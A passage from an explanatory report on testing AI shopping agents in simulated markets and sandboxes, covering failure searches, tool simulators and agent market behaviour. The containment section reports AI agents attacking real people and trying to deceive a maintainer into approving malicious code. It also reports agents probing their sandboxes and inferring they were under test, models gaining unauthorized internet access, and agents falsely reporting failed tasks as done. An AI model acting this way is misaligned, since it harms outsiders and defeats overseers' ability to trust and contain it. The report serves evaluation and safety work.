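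Even the full design has only two levels per condition. Bankes points out that a gradual change in an input can make a model's output jump, so testing only the extremes can miss what happens in between. A sensible next step is to vary the share of sellers that use agents from 0% to 100% in small increments and see where overspending begins to rise. However, as Taillandier and colleagues note, the cost of running language models can make such sweeps impractical, and cheaper substitutes may behave differently.

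Eighty runs are also far too few to detect rare failures. At a rate of 50 incidents per 100,000 tasks, they would produce an average of 0.04 incidents. Evaluators could instead measure a more common warning sign, such as the agent agreeing to a price above its limit before correcting itself.

### Searching for environments that produce failures

Evaluators can also use a program to search for environments in which the agent fails. The program, which may itself use a language model, proposes an environment, runs the agent in it and scores how close the agent came to failing. It then keeps the environments where the agent did worst, varies them and repeats the process. Lempert and colleagues consider computers particularly good at searching for counterexamples to theories that people have grown fond of. People can also choose stresses by hand, as Akkil and colleagues did with simulated phishing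 in *Emergence World*.

The search needs limits, or it will fill the simulated market with sellers that would not exist in a real one. Within those limits, one repeatable failure can refute the claim that an agent never exceeds its budget. Bankes similarly observes that one plausible model can serve as an existence proof against a mistaken common-sense argument.

The program chose environments that were likely to make the agent fail, so the share in which it failed is not the agent's overall failure rate. Suppose the agent always fails in ten of 10,000 environments and never in the rest. A search that tries 200 environments might find eight of those ten. The agent would then have failed in 4% of the environments tried, although it fails in only 0.1% of all of them. A better search would raise the 4% even if the agent stayed the same. The 0.1% is the agent's failure rate only if the agent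 is equally likely to encounter each environment.

To estimate a failure rate, evaluators have to draw a fresh sample of environments using weights stated beforehand. They can still use a search for failures to decide which environments to oversample and then give less weight in the estimate. If the search finds no failures, that is some evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger the better the search is at finding failures that evaluators already know exist.

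### What if evaluators imagine the wrong future?

Evaluators will probably get future conditions wrong, at least in the details. Lempert and colleagues accept that the factors that matter most in the long run may be hard to imagine from today's experience. Testing a wide range of conditions makes these errors less damaging, because only one simulated market has to be close enough to the real one to lead to the right decision. Finding a threshold also reduces the need for exact forecasts. For example, if overspending jumps once 40% of sellers use agents, a company doesn't need to forecast the exact share for 2030. It can measure the current share and tighten its spending limits as that share approaches 40%.

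Neither approach helps with a condition that nobody thought to include. If the simulated buyers cannot form purchasing groups, varying the number of sellers' agents will not show what happens when buyers do. Bankes compares this bias to looking for a lost coin only where the light is good. Inviting outsiders to propose conditions would reduce the problem but not remove it. The objection is therefore valid against a claim that an agent is safe in any future market, but much weaker against a finding that the agent overspends in a particular one.

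Evaluators are also less likely to cling to a bad guess if they state in advance which observation would lead them to retire a scenario. For example, a scenario might assume that nearly all agents' orders go through commerce protocols. In Forter's network, the share was 20% in late November 2026. The evaluators might decide to retire the scenario if that share is still below 30% at the end of 2028. Without a date and a number, they could always say that the change was merely late. They would stop running the retired scenario, but their findings about the agent's behavior under those conditions would remain valid and would become useful again if the share later rose.

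## How is a simulated deployment environment built and contained?

To test the shopping agent in a market full of sellers' agents, someone has to program that market. The program must track goods and money, respond when an agent acts, and reset to the same starting point for the next run. It must also keep the agent's actions from reaching real shops and people.

### The parts of a sandbox

Every sandbox needs a stored state that records facts such as which laptops are in stock, who has ordered what and how much money each party has. Without it, an agent could buy the last laptop twice, or cancel an order and then get a message that it has shipped. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta, presents Agents Research Environments, a platform in which simulated apps hold this state. Meta's first world on the platform imitates a smartphone, with 101 tools and 12 apps, such as email, calendar and shopping.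 For each phone, a language model wrote the contacts, messages and appointments of an invented person, about 400,000 tokens of text on average. This data has to be consistent across the apps, or an agent's mistakes would be hard to tell apart from errors in the data.

Agents should access this state only through a fixed set of tools. If an agent could edit the stored data directly, it could mark its own order as paid, which no real shop would allow. Meta's platform separates read tools, which look up data, from write tools, which change it, and can reserve sensitive tools for the simulated user.

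The other agents in a market need people or businesses to represent. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built at Microsoft, each customer wants certain items and amenities, and each business has a menu and prices. Evaluators need to know what the customer wants to judge whether a purchase was good. Both sides also need private information. A buyer's agent doesn't know in advance which businesses can fill the order or at what price, and a seller's agent doesn't know the customer's budget. If all this information were shared, the agents would have little to ask or bargain over, and evaluators couldn't test whether an agent gives away its customer's budget.

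A ledger records every payment in one place. Language models sometimes claim to have done things they haven't, so evaluators who relied on the agents' own accounts would miss some unauthorized payments. The ledger shows that an agent overpaid but not why, so evaluators also need a log of every message and tool call. With the log, they can tell whether the agent misread its spending limit or a seller persuaded it to exceed the limit.

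Between runs, evaluators reset the world to its saved starting state. Otherwise the first run's purchases would carry over and affect the second run's result. Evaluators also fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so that the same delivery is late in every run. The world then responds the same way to the same actions, although the agent's actions still vary between runs.

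### Scoring a run

Agents Research Environments scores a run by comparing the agent's write actions with a set that a human annotator marked as correct. It uses rules to check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model to judge free text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for the platform, tested this scorer on 450 runs that people had already judged, and it matched the human judgments 98% of the time. A language model that judged whole runs by itself matched them 72% of the time, and nearly half of the runs it passed were failures.

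The scorer doesn't check how an agent looked up information, so the researchers could change the environment without changing the correct answers. They reran 160 tasks with agents in place of the apps, then reran them with random tool failures and irrelevant messages. Evaluators can use the same method to compare an agent under present and future conditions without writing new tasks. However, the app agents work for the same user as the main agent, so their interests don't oppose the main agent's as a seller's would.

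The method also needs tasks with a single correct set of actions. An agent that sends the right message through the wrong app fails. In a market, many different purchases may be acceptable, so Bansal and colleagues calculate how much customer i gains from transaction j:

$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

Here P is the price, and F is 1 if the order includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. V is what a fully satisfactory order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If someone wants a dinner that costs $20 on average, from a restaurant with parking, V is $40. If the agent gets this dinner for $18, the customer gains $22. If it pays $18 to a restaurant without parking, the customer loses $18.

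The researchers generated all the customers and businesses themselves, so they know the best purchase available to each customer, which nobody knows for real shoppers, and can measure how far short of it an agent falls. This measure doesn't cover conduct, so an agent that gets a low price by lying to the seller scores well. Evaluators therefore need a separate count of incidents such as unauthorized payments.

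### Adding a refund to the market

Each agent in Magentic Marketplace is a separate program that exchanges messages with a central server, much as a browser does with a website. An evaluator can therefore replace the model behind one seller and leave the rest of the market unchanged. The server has three endpoints, which are addresses that each accept one kind of request:

- At the register endpoint, an agent sends its name and a short description, and receives a key that identifies it in later requests.
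- At the protocol endpoint, it asks which actions exist and receives a list with each action's name and the details it requires.
- At the action endpoint, it carries out one of those actions.

Agents in the market can take five actions: search for businesses, send a text message, propose an order, pay, and collect new messages. To buy dinner, for example, a buyer's agent searches, writes to a few restaurants and receives a proposal with items and prices. It pays by quoting the proposal's number, and the server records the transaction. Only buyers' agents can search and pay, and only sellers' agents can propose orders.

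The agents look up the list of possible requests while they are running, so an evaluator can add to it later without having to update every program, as many systems require. Bansal and colleagues give refunds as an example. An evaluator would first write the server's code for a refund, which might check that the payment exists and hasn't already been refunded, and then return the simulated money. The evaluator would then add a "refund" entry to the list, stating that the request needs a transaction number and a reason.

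The next time an agent asks for the list, it receives the new entry too. An agent that runs on a language model can read the entry and start using it, while an older agent that follows fixed rules ignores it and goes on buying dinners as before. The evaluator doesn't have to rewrite either agent.

The evaluator still has to decide how refunds work and write those rules into the server's code, including whether the seller has to agree and how long the customer has to ask. Each choice changes the rules of the market. The scoring must also change, because the formula has no term for refunds. If the customer without parking gets a full refund, they are back at zero, but the formula would still give a loss of $18.

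According to Bansal and colleagues, evaluators can add new actions without disrupting existing experiments. That is true of the software, but results from before and after the change may not be comparable. For example, a buyer's agent that sees refunds are available may accept doubtful offers it would otherwise have refused, even if it never requests a refund. To measure the effect, evaluators need to run the market with and without the new action, using the same customers, businesses and models. Agents in the published experiments also don't learn from earlier transactions, so sellers would never begin to avoid customers who often ask for refunds.

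### Time that passes while the agent works

In many benchmarks, the simulated world pauses while the agent thinks, so a seller's offer can't expire and no new message can arrive in the meantime. In Agents Research Environments, time keeps passing and the world changes whether or not the agent acts. The platform keeps a queue of upcoming events. Some happen at a set time, some follow another event after a delay, and some happen only if a condition is met. For example, a ride can be cancelled only if the agent has booked it.

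In one *ARE* scenario, a user wants the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father. The agent asks her in a chat app and looks for her answer there, but she replies by email. A notification about the email arrives during the search, and the agent has to change its plan. Evaluators can choose which events produce notifications. At the lowest setting, only the user's messages do, so the agent would have to check the inbox without being prompted. When the agent has nothing to do, it can call a waiting tool that skips the simulation to the next event, so a scenario that covers several hours can finish in minutes.

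Gaia2 contains 1,120 tasks in the simulated phone, whose clock keeps running while a model produces text. One group of tasks depends on timing. For example, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Froger and colleagues ran this group once with thinking time counted and once as if the model answered instantly. With instant answers, GPT-5, set to reason at length, solved 34.4% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 26.7%. With thinking time counted, the ranking reversed, with Claude 4 Sonnet solving 8.1% and GPT-5 solving none.

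GPT-5's score on tasks with many steps but no deadline rose from 31.9% at the lowest reasoning setting to 69.2% at the highest, while its score on the timed tasks fell from 5.2% to zero. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be both faster and more capable. But evaluators who simulate a fast market still have to decide whether simulated time passes while the agent reasons, and that decision can reverse the ranking.

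Some failures on timed tasks came from the surrounding software, which lets the agent make only one tool call at a time, even though a few tasks need several actions within a narrow window. The timed tasks also last at most five minutes, and the clock stops while the agent waits for its user, so they reveal little about an agent that runs for weeks.

### Replicas, language models and live services

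Evaluators can provide an agent's environment in three ways. They can write an executable replica, which is a working copy of a service in ordinary code. They can have a language model simulate the service's responses, as OpenAI did when it replayed coding agents' work. Or they can connect the agent to the live service.

| | Executable replica | Language model as the service | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|
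| Control | High, since evaluators write every rule | Moderate, since the model may not follow its instructions | Low, since the owner can change the service |
| Repeatability | High with a saved state and seed | Lower, since responses vary between runs | Low |
| Cost | A lot of programming, then cheap runs | Little programming, but a model call for every response | Little programming, but fees, accounts and cleaning up |
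| Realism | Good for the rules in the code, poor for anything the programmers left out | Broad, but the model can invent responses no real service would give | Highest for services that exist today |
| Danger | Low if isolated | Low if isolated | The agent can affect real people |

Live services have the advantage that the evaluator did not invent them. But websites change between runs, which *ARE* describes as a particular problem for studying tasks in which the agent changes something. Live services can also provide only the parts of the future market that already exist.

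Most simulated markets should probably combine the first two methods. Magentic Marketplace uses code for search and payments and language models for the conversations between buyers and sellers. This division is sensible because a payment must have exactly one result, while a seller can describe a laptop in many acceptable ways. If a language model also kept the accounts, it might omit an order or process the same refund twice, and evaluators could mistake its error for the agent's.

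Meta's platform can also connect an agent to real apps, so developers can use the same interface in testing and in deployment. This makes it easy to move from a simulated email app to a real one, but it also means that a small change of settings can determine whether an agent's message reaches a real person.

### Keeping the agent contained

In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated sandbox and telling it to find out how and why it was there. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.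 The study shows what an agent can find out when told to look, but not how often an agent given an ordinary shopping task would try.

This matters partly because many tests require outside services, and an agent could include what it has learned in its requests to them. Even read-only tools carry this risk. A web search changes nothing in the simulated market, but it sends the agent's query to the company that runs the search engine. The agent also worked out that it was in an evaluation, and an agent that knows this may behave differently. Removing as much detail as possible may not help, because an empty environment can itself be a sign of a test, as AISI points out. A world with years of plausible messages and receipts would probably raise less suspicion, but it takes more work to build.

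In July 2026, one of the institute's tests affected a real software project. Agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Anthropic confirms in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public project and deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

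No agent escaped from the sandbox, because the internet connection was part of the design. AISI also found setup mistakes in a number of runs, where faulty instructions made the task appear to the agent to be unsolvable within its intended scope. But some agents acted the same way with correct instructions, so better instructions alone would not have prevented the incident.

The live connection also weakened the experiment. One agent left material on a public website, and agents in other runs found and used it. The institute could reset its own machines between runs but not the internet. Those runs were therefore not independent, and counting them as separate trials would overstate the evidence.

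In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) concludes that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An agent may not hold back even if it can tell that the people involved are real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the model in simulated copies of the original evaluation. It often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

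A test environment can also be connected to the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests by the same evaluation partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company discovered through its logs only in August, too late to stop it. To catch such an error in advance, a sandbox could try to reach an outside address before every run and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

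A live connection makes a test more realistic but also creates a risk of harm, so evaluators should ask what each connection adds to the result. The shopping agent may need real product descriptions, but saved copies of the pages are usually enough, even if their prices go out of date. A simulated ledger can replace a real bank because it is enough to reveal an unauthorized payment. If the agent has to write to sellers, language models can answer in their place.

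When a test requires a live service, evaluators can limit which addresses the agent can reach and what it can send, and have someone ready to stop the run. AISI adopted a similar approach after the July incident. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and now requires a specific reason before giving an agent internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 the institute had tightened that access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and revised how it designs them. The institute then resumed most of its testing.

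## Can language models imitate tools that have not been built?

An evaluator who wants to test the shopping agent with a charge-dispute tool that no card company offers yet has to supply the card company's replies. Programming them takes work, so a tempting shortcut is a tool simulator, a program that usually uses a language model to invent the response a real tool would give.

### How a tool simulator works

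The simulator receives a description of the tool, the history so far and the agent's latest call. Suppose the described tool opens a dispute over a card payment and needs a payment number and a reason. The history shows that the agent paid $900 for a laptop, which arrived broken. The agent now calls the tool with that payment's number and the reason "damaged". The simulator might respond that dispute 17 is open and that the seller has ten days to reply.

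Some simulators also update a stored state. Here, the simulator would add a record for dispute 17 and change the payment's status from "settled" to "disputed". When the agent asks about the dispute later, the simulator can look up the record. Other simulators have to infer what has already happened from the conversation.

The approach goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in 2023. It used a language model to emulate an agent's tools so that researchers could look for risky behavior in a sandbox. Developers have since begun to train agents in simulated environments as well as test them. Some simulators can now read files and run code, and researchers have started to measure how accurate the simulators are.

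The simplest kind of simulation is still in use because it covers many tools cheaply. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios involving more than 1,000 tools. One model, Kimi-k2.5, played the agent, the tools and the user. If the model misreads a tool's description when it plays the agent, it will probably misread it the same way when it plays the tool, and the mistake will look like a success.

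### How often is the simulated state correct?

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, compared simulators' answers with the results of running real code. They describe one simulated step as

$$(\hat{o}, \hat{\Delta}) = f(s, a, c), \qquad \hat{s}' = \text{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta})$$

where s is the state before the call, a is the call and c is the tool's code. The language model f predicts a response ô and a list of changes Δ̂. Applying those changes to s gives the predicted new state ŝ′. The researchers then ran the code to get the true response and state. A feedback match requires the predicted response to be identical to the true one, and a state match requires every field of the predicted state to be correct.

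The benchmark has 400 samples from 167 small environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. The table gives the share of state matches for two general models and for a small model that the researchers trained for this task.

| Changes the call should make | Samples | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Specialized simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22% | 40% | 58% |
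| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4% | 26% | 12% |
| All samples | 400 | 32.5% | 42.0% | 45.3% |

All seven general models were almost perfect when nothing should change but did badly when several things should. GPT-5.4 and some others did better on 7–12 changes than on 3–6, mostly because some of the large updates are repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive days in a calendar. Accuracy also fell steeply on a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes. The best model got 81% right with one change and 39% with two, and no model exceeded 6% with five. Letting the models reason first raised the best overall score only from 42.3% to 43.5%.

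Exact matching is a harsh standard. In one sample, a model identified all five fields that should change but failed because its prediction for one of them, the time of a login check, was about 34 seconds off. Nobody could predict such a value from the code alone, and a practical simulator could read a clock. Among samples with three or more changes, 23–28% of failures include a field of this kind. Counting all of those failures as successes would raise GPT-5.4's score on these samples only from 19% to about 42%.

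Many of the other errors would matter under any standard. Four models rejected a call to add three wildlife sightings to a database, for reasons that appear nowhere in the code. Three of them called valid latitudes, such as 38.75, invalid. In another sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed on the grounds that it was already completed, although the state it had just received listed the task as in progress. These models seem to have relied on how such software usually works instead of on the code they were given. This would be especially harmful with a new tool, whose rules may differ from the usual ones.

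A wrong state is hard to notice when the response looks right. For four of the models, 50–64% of the failures with three or more changes came with a fully correct response. In a dispute, the agent might read that the customer has received a refund while the stored balance stays the same. An evaluator who compares the agent's report with the ledger would wrongly conclude that the agent had lied.

The specialized simulator was trained on 6,230 examples and has four billion parameters, far fewer than most of the general models. Overall, it beat the best general model by only 12 samples out of 400, but it did clearly better on calls with a few changes. On calls with five changes it got 2% right, no better than the others. When the researchers used it in a system that generates practice environments for agents, costs fell by more than 90% and the number of environments that passed the quality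 check rose from 191 to 204. They concede that this check resembles the simulator's training data, so the higher pass count is partly circular.

The benchmark gives simulators the tool's code, which makes their task easier in one respect than imitating an unbuilt tool, for which they would have only a description. An evaluator who had the code would normally just run the tool.

### Errors over a long run

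*EnvSimBench* tests single steps and supplies the correct state before each one. In a real simulation, the agent takes many steps, and the simulator builds on its own earlier output. If each of n steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a run without errors is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = p^n$$

A simulator that is right on 90% of steps produces an error-free 20-step run only 12% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the figure is 82%. According to Williams and colleagues, a coding agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Over 200 steps, a simulator with 99% accuracy has a 13% chance of an error-free run, and it needs 99.9% accuracy to reach 82%.

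Steps that only look something up are much easier to simulate than steps that change something. Suppose a run has 15 lookups, all simulated correctly, and five calls that each change one thing. The best model simulated such calls correctly 81% of the time, and at that rate about 35% of runs would be free of errors.

These figures are rough. Errors probably cluster, because a simulator that models a tool incorrectly repeats the mistake, so error-free runs are probably more common than the formula predicts. Many errors are also harmless. But a single error, such as a wrong balance, can spoil a result by making later steps by both the simulator and the agent wrong. Handling payments in ordinary code, as Magentic Marketplace does, avoids many errors like this. Evaluators should check the simulator's steps before attributing a failed run to the agent.

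### Imitating tools that already exist

A simulator can do much better when it has more than a description. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 runs in which coding agents had worked for OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 continued runs that GPT-5.4 had begun, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, was given the shared beginning with a real and a simulated continuation, and had to pick the real one.

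Without the four aids in the table, the simulation had a realism win rate of 11.6%, meaning that the judge took it for the real run in 11.6% of comparisons. With all four, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a judge who could not tell the difference. Each aid the researchers tested appeared to help by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

| Aid | Use with an existing tool | What remains for the dispute tool |
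|---|---|---|
| The original run | If the agent repeats a call, the simulator can repeat the real response, including any service failure | Nothing about disputes, since no run contains one |
| The code and files as they were at the time | The simulator can run the agent's commands and return the actual results | The shop's own records, but no code for disputes |
| A database of past calls and responses | The simulator can see what the tool's responses look like | Responses from other payment tools |
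| Read-only access to network services | The simulator can find out what a request would probably have returned | Details of the payment, but not of the dispute |

This is an impressive result for existing tools, but a realism win rate does not measure whether the state is correct. The judge can reject only what looks wrong, and in *EnvSimBench* the model GLM-5 gave exactly the right response to 82% of the calls that changed something but got the state right for only 21%. OpenAI's simulator should make fewer errors of this kind because it can run many commands for real. The researchers also tuned the instructions for the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might spot signs of simulation that this one missed. Reassuringly, when GPT-5.4 reran its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs.

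In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test agents on personal apps such as Slack and the workplace app Lark, which require private accounts. The apps' tools are offered through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The researchers set up test accounts, sent the servers many calls, including deliberately faulty ones, and recorded the real responses. A language model then used the recorded responses to write a Python program imitating each tool, so the simulated tools run as ordinary code.

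To check the programs, the researchers took 50 real calls to Lark, half of which had succeeded, and recreated the state before each one. In 94% of cases, the programs agreed with the real app about whether the call should succeed. A simulator based only on the documentation agreed in 58%, where guessing would give 50%. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, often because of made-up rules, and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. Fifty calls to one app are a small sample, and whether a call succeeds is only part of its result. Still, the documentation-only result is the most relevant here because, of these cases, that simulator comes closest to imitating a tool that does not exist yet.

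### Replacing the missing records

For the dispute tool, an evaluator has almost none of OpenAI's aids, no live server to send test calls to, and no true response to score the simulator against. The evaluator can still decide exactly how the tool should work and make sure the simulation follows those decisions.

Imitating an unbuilt tool begins with a written specification. For a tool that handles disputes between buyers and sellers, it should state who can open a dispute, how long the seller has to reply, what evidence counts and where the money is held in the meantime. If the description is too short, the simulator has to fill in these details itself and may do so differently each time. Writing the specification also lets other people see and criticize assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden.

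Executable code can then enforce the specification. For a tool that opens a dispute, moves money and records a decision, the program may be short. A language model can write it from the specification, whereas in Wang and colleagues' work the model wrote code from observed responses. A person then has to check only one program, while a simulator that generates each response afresh can make a new mistake at every call.

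Language models can also produce many possible future versions of existing tools by editing their code. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how MCP servers had changed over time and derived 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool or tightening the limits on a value. They had language models apply these changes to the source code of 123 servers. In one example, a tool for finding train tickets gains a setting for the minimum price. This is a sensible way to simulate ordinary updates because it follows patterns seen in real ones. For the same reason, it's less suited to simulating a tool unlike any that developers have built.

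Invariants are conditions that must hold however the tool works, so an evaluator can check them without knowing the true response. Suppose the customer has $100, the seller has $5,000 and the card company's holding account is empty, for a total of $5,100. When the dispute over the laptop opens, $900 moves from the seller to the holding account. If the customer wins, the $900 moves to the customer, who then has $1,000. The total stays at $5,100 throughout. If the simulator pays the customer without taking the money from anyone, the total becomes $6,000, and a simple program can detect the error and stop the run. The total would still be $5,100 if the $900 went to the wrong customer, so the evaluator also needs other checks, such as checking that only the original payer receives a refund.

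The specification may still differ from the tool that a card company eventually builds. Evaluators can find out how much that matters by creating several versions of the tool. For example, one version might give the seller ten days to reply, another might pay the customer immediately and investigate later, and a third might require the customer to return the laptop first. If the agent files unjustified disputes in about 3% of runs in every version, the result probably doesn't depend much on these details. If the rate is 3% in two versions and 20% in the one with immediate payment, the evaluators have found a detail that the card company should consider before it builds the tool.

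It helps if different people or models write the versions without seeing each other's code, because they are then less likely to fill a gap in the specification in the same way. The versions will still share any mistake in the specification.

### How agents cope with new and changing tools

Agents already face frequent changes to their tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* traced 515 MCP servers through their published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4% on servers that the researchers had altered. New and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference.

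Added tools may hurt because the agent has more to choose from. *ToolSandbox* (2024) can vary this by adding 3, 10 or all of its remaining tools to those a task requires, starting with the most similar ones. Catalogs have since grown, and the agents in Emergence World had more than 120 tools. When Wang and colleagues offered agents every available tool instead of only those from the relevant servers, GPT-5's accuracy on the steps it had to carry out fell from 46.2% to 29.3%, but two of the other four models did slightly better.

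The agents in these experiments had no experience with the tools, whereas a deployed agent may have months of notes on how to use them. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such experience becomes harmful after a tool changes. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each with two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar calls the people at a meeting "attendees" and the other calls them "guests". Six models did a task on one version and then a similar task on either the same version or the other one. A third set of runs included only the final task.

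In some tests, the documentation gave the range of a value without its meaning, such as priorities from 1 to 4 without saying which was highest. In these tests, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with out-of-date experience in 23%. With complete documentation, agents with no experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, but those with out-of-date experience succeeded in 26–49%. Many of the agents with out-of-date experience wrote "attendees" even though the definition they were given listed "guests". The service accepted the request and stored a meeting with no participants. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation and out-of-date experience, the agent reported that it had done the task.

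Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Checking the stored result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. The compared agents differed only in which version they had gained their experience on, so the study has strong internal validity. Its services are small and each change affects one detail, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

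If the shopping agent starts a test in a future market with an empty memory, it may do well there and still fail after release, because the deployed agent will remember how today's shops work. Evaluators should first let it work in a copy of today's market and then switch to the new one. They should also let it gain this experience by itself. Xu and colleagues found that when researchers wrote the earlier history by hand and included one checking step, most of the harm disappeared, because the agents copied the checking too.

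The simulated tools should also sometimes fail without an error message, as the calendar did. In Kraishan's *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. A simulator that returns an error message for every failure would therefore make the agent look more reliable than it is.

Changes during a task seem harder still. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paused coding agents partway through a task and saved everything. Each agent then continued twice from that point, once as before and once after a change to the code, the goal, the tools or something else that mattered. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. In the scenarios where a tool or its login session changed, none of the 17 systems completed both continuations in any pair.

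Every system failed completely, but that gives little idea of how close they came, because one oversight was enough to fail a run. Each run had to pass every check, including that the agent kept earlier work that was still valid. The researchers made sure that a correct solution remained possible after each change, and the unchanged continuations show that many of the agents' failures came from the change and not from the difficulty of the task.

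A future tool may also be unlike anything the agent has seen in training. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) created an extreme version of this by giving 28 tools random names and removing their documentation, so agents had to find out what each tool did by trying it. Each episode had five tasks in a row. On average, 15 models completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes with normal tools and 32% with scrambled ones.

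Individual models varied widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed every scrambled episode, while several others completed none. Unfamiliar tools alone are therefore no longer a serious obstacle for the strongest of these models, at least in a small simulated system. Real new tools will usually come with some documentation, which should make them easier to use.

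The researchers then added three further difficulties: some tools swapped names between tasks, calls failed at random, and some tasks had to be finished within a limited number of steps. With all three, the average fell to 3%. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode when only the names changed or only the calls failed, and 70% when only the step limit applied. With all three at once, it completed none of its 20 episodes, although it solved an average of nearly three of the five tasks in each. An evaluator who had tested each difficulty separately would have expected it to complete most of the episodes.

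## How do agents behave in markets made up of other agents?

In Magentic Marketplace, language models act as both buyers and sellers. Bansal and colleagues filled it with invented Mexican restaurants or contractors and ran each experiment five times, with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or a crew with background checks. Only some of the businesses that sold the items also offered the extras.

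### One purchase

The scoring formula, value × fit − price, penalizes an incomplete order far more than an expensive one. One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas for about $10.99, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If $10.99 is also the average price, a satisfactory order is worth twice that, or $21.98. Suppose three restaurants sell the dish:

| Restaurant | Price | Seating and music | Customer's gain |
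|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9.50 | Both | $12.48 |
| B | $8.50 | No live music | −$8.50 |
| C | $12.00 | Both | $9.98 |

The researchers compared the agents with four simple rules for choosing a business. A rule that uses only the menus picks at random and would gain $4.65 on average here. One that uses menus and prices picks the cheapest restaurant, B, and loses $8.50. One that uses menus and extras picks A or C at random and gains $11.23 on average. One that uses all this information picks A.

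This customer loses only $2.50 by choosing C instead of A, but almost $21 by choosing B. An agent can therefore score well under this formula by checking the extras carefully, even if it hardly compares prices.

### How well the agents bought

Welfare is the sum of all customers' gains. In the more realistic version of the market, the buyer's agent wrote its own search query and received businesses in pages of ten. The commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, achieved higher welfare than both the rule that used only menus and the rule that used menus and prices. When each agent instead received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum welfare. The agents were evidently good at getting information from sellers once they had found the right ones.

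When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but the extra conversations did not improve its outcomes.

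The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive early and be hard to resist. They think the decline may come from weak agents combined with the study's market design, and may not occur in agent markets generally.

### The advantage of answering first

Buyers' agents strongly preferred the first offer they received, accepting it in 60–100% of cases depending on the model and the type of business. They rarely accepted the third. The reported advantage of answering first was 10- to 30-fold, but it was smallest for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, which accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference. A seller in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from cutting its price.

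These percentages don't show how much the customers lost. Accepting the first offer is reasonable if later ones are no better, and GPT-4.1 came close to the highest possible welfare despite its preference for first offers. The harm is greater when unsuitable businesses reply fastest. A marketplace could reduce the reward for speed by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together, although an agent might then favor whichever offer was listed first.

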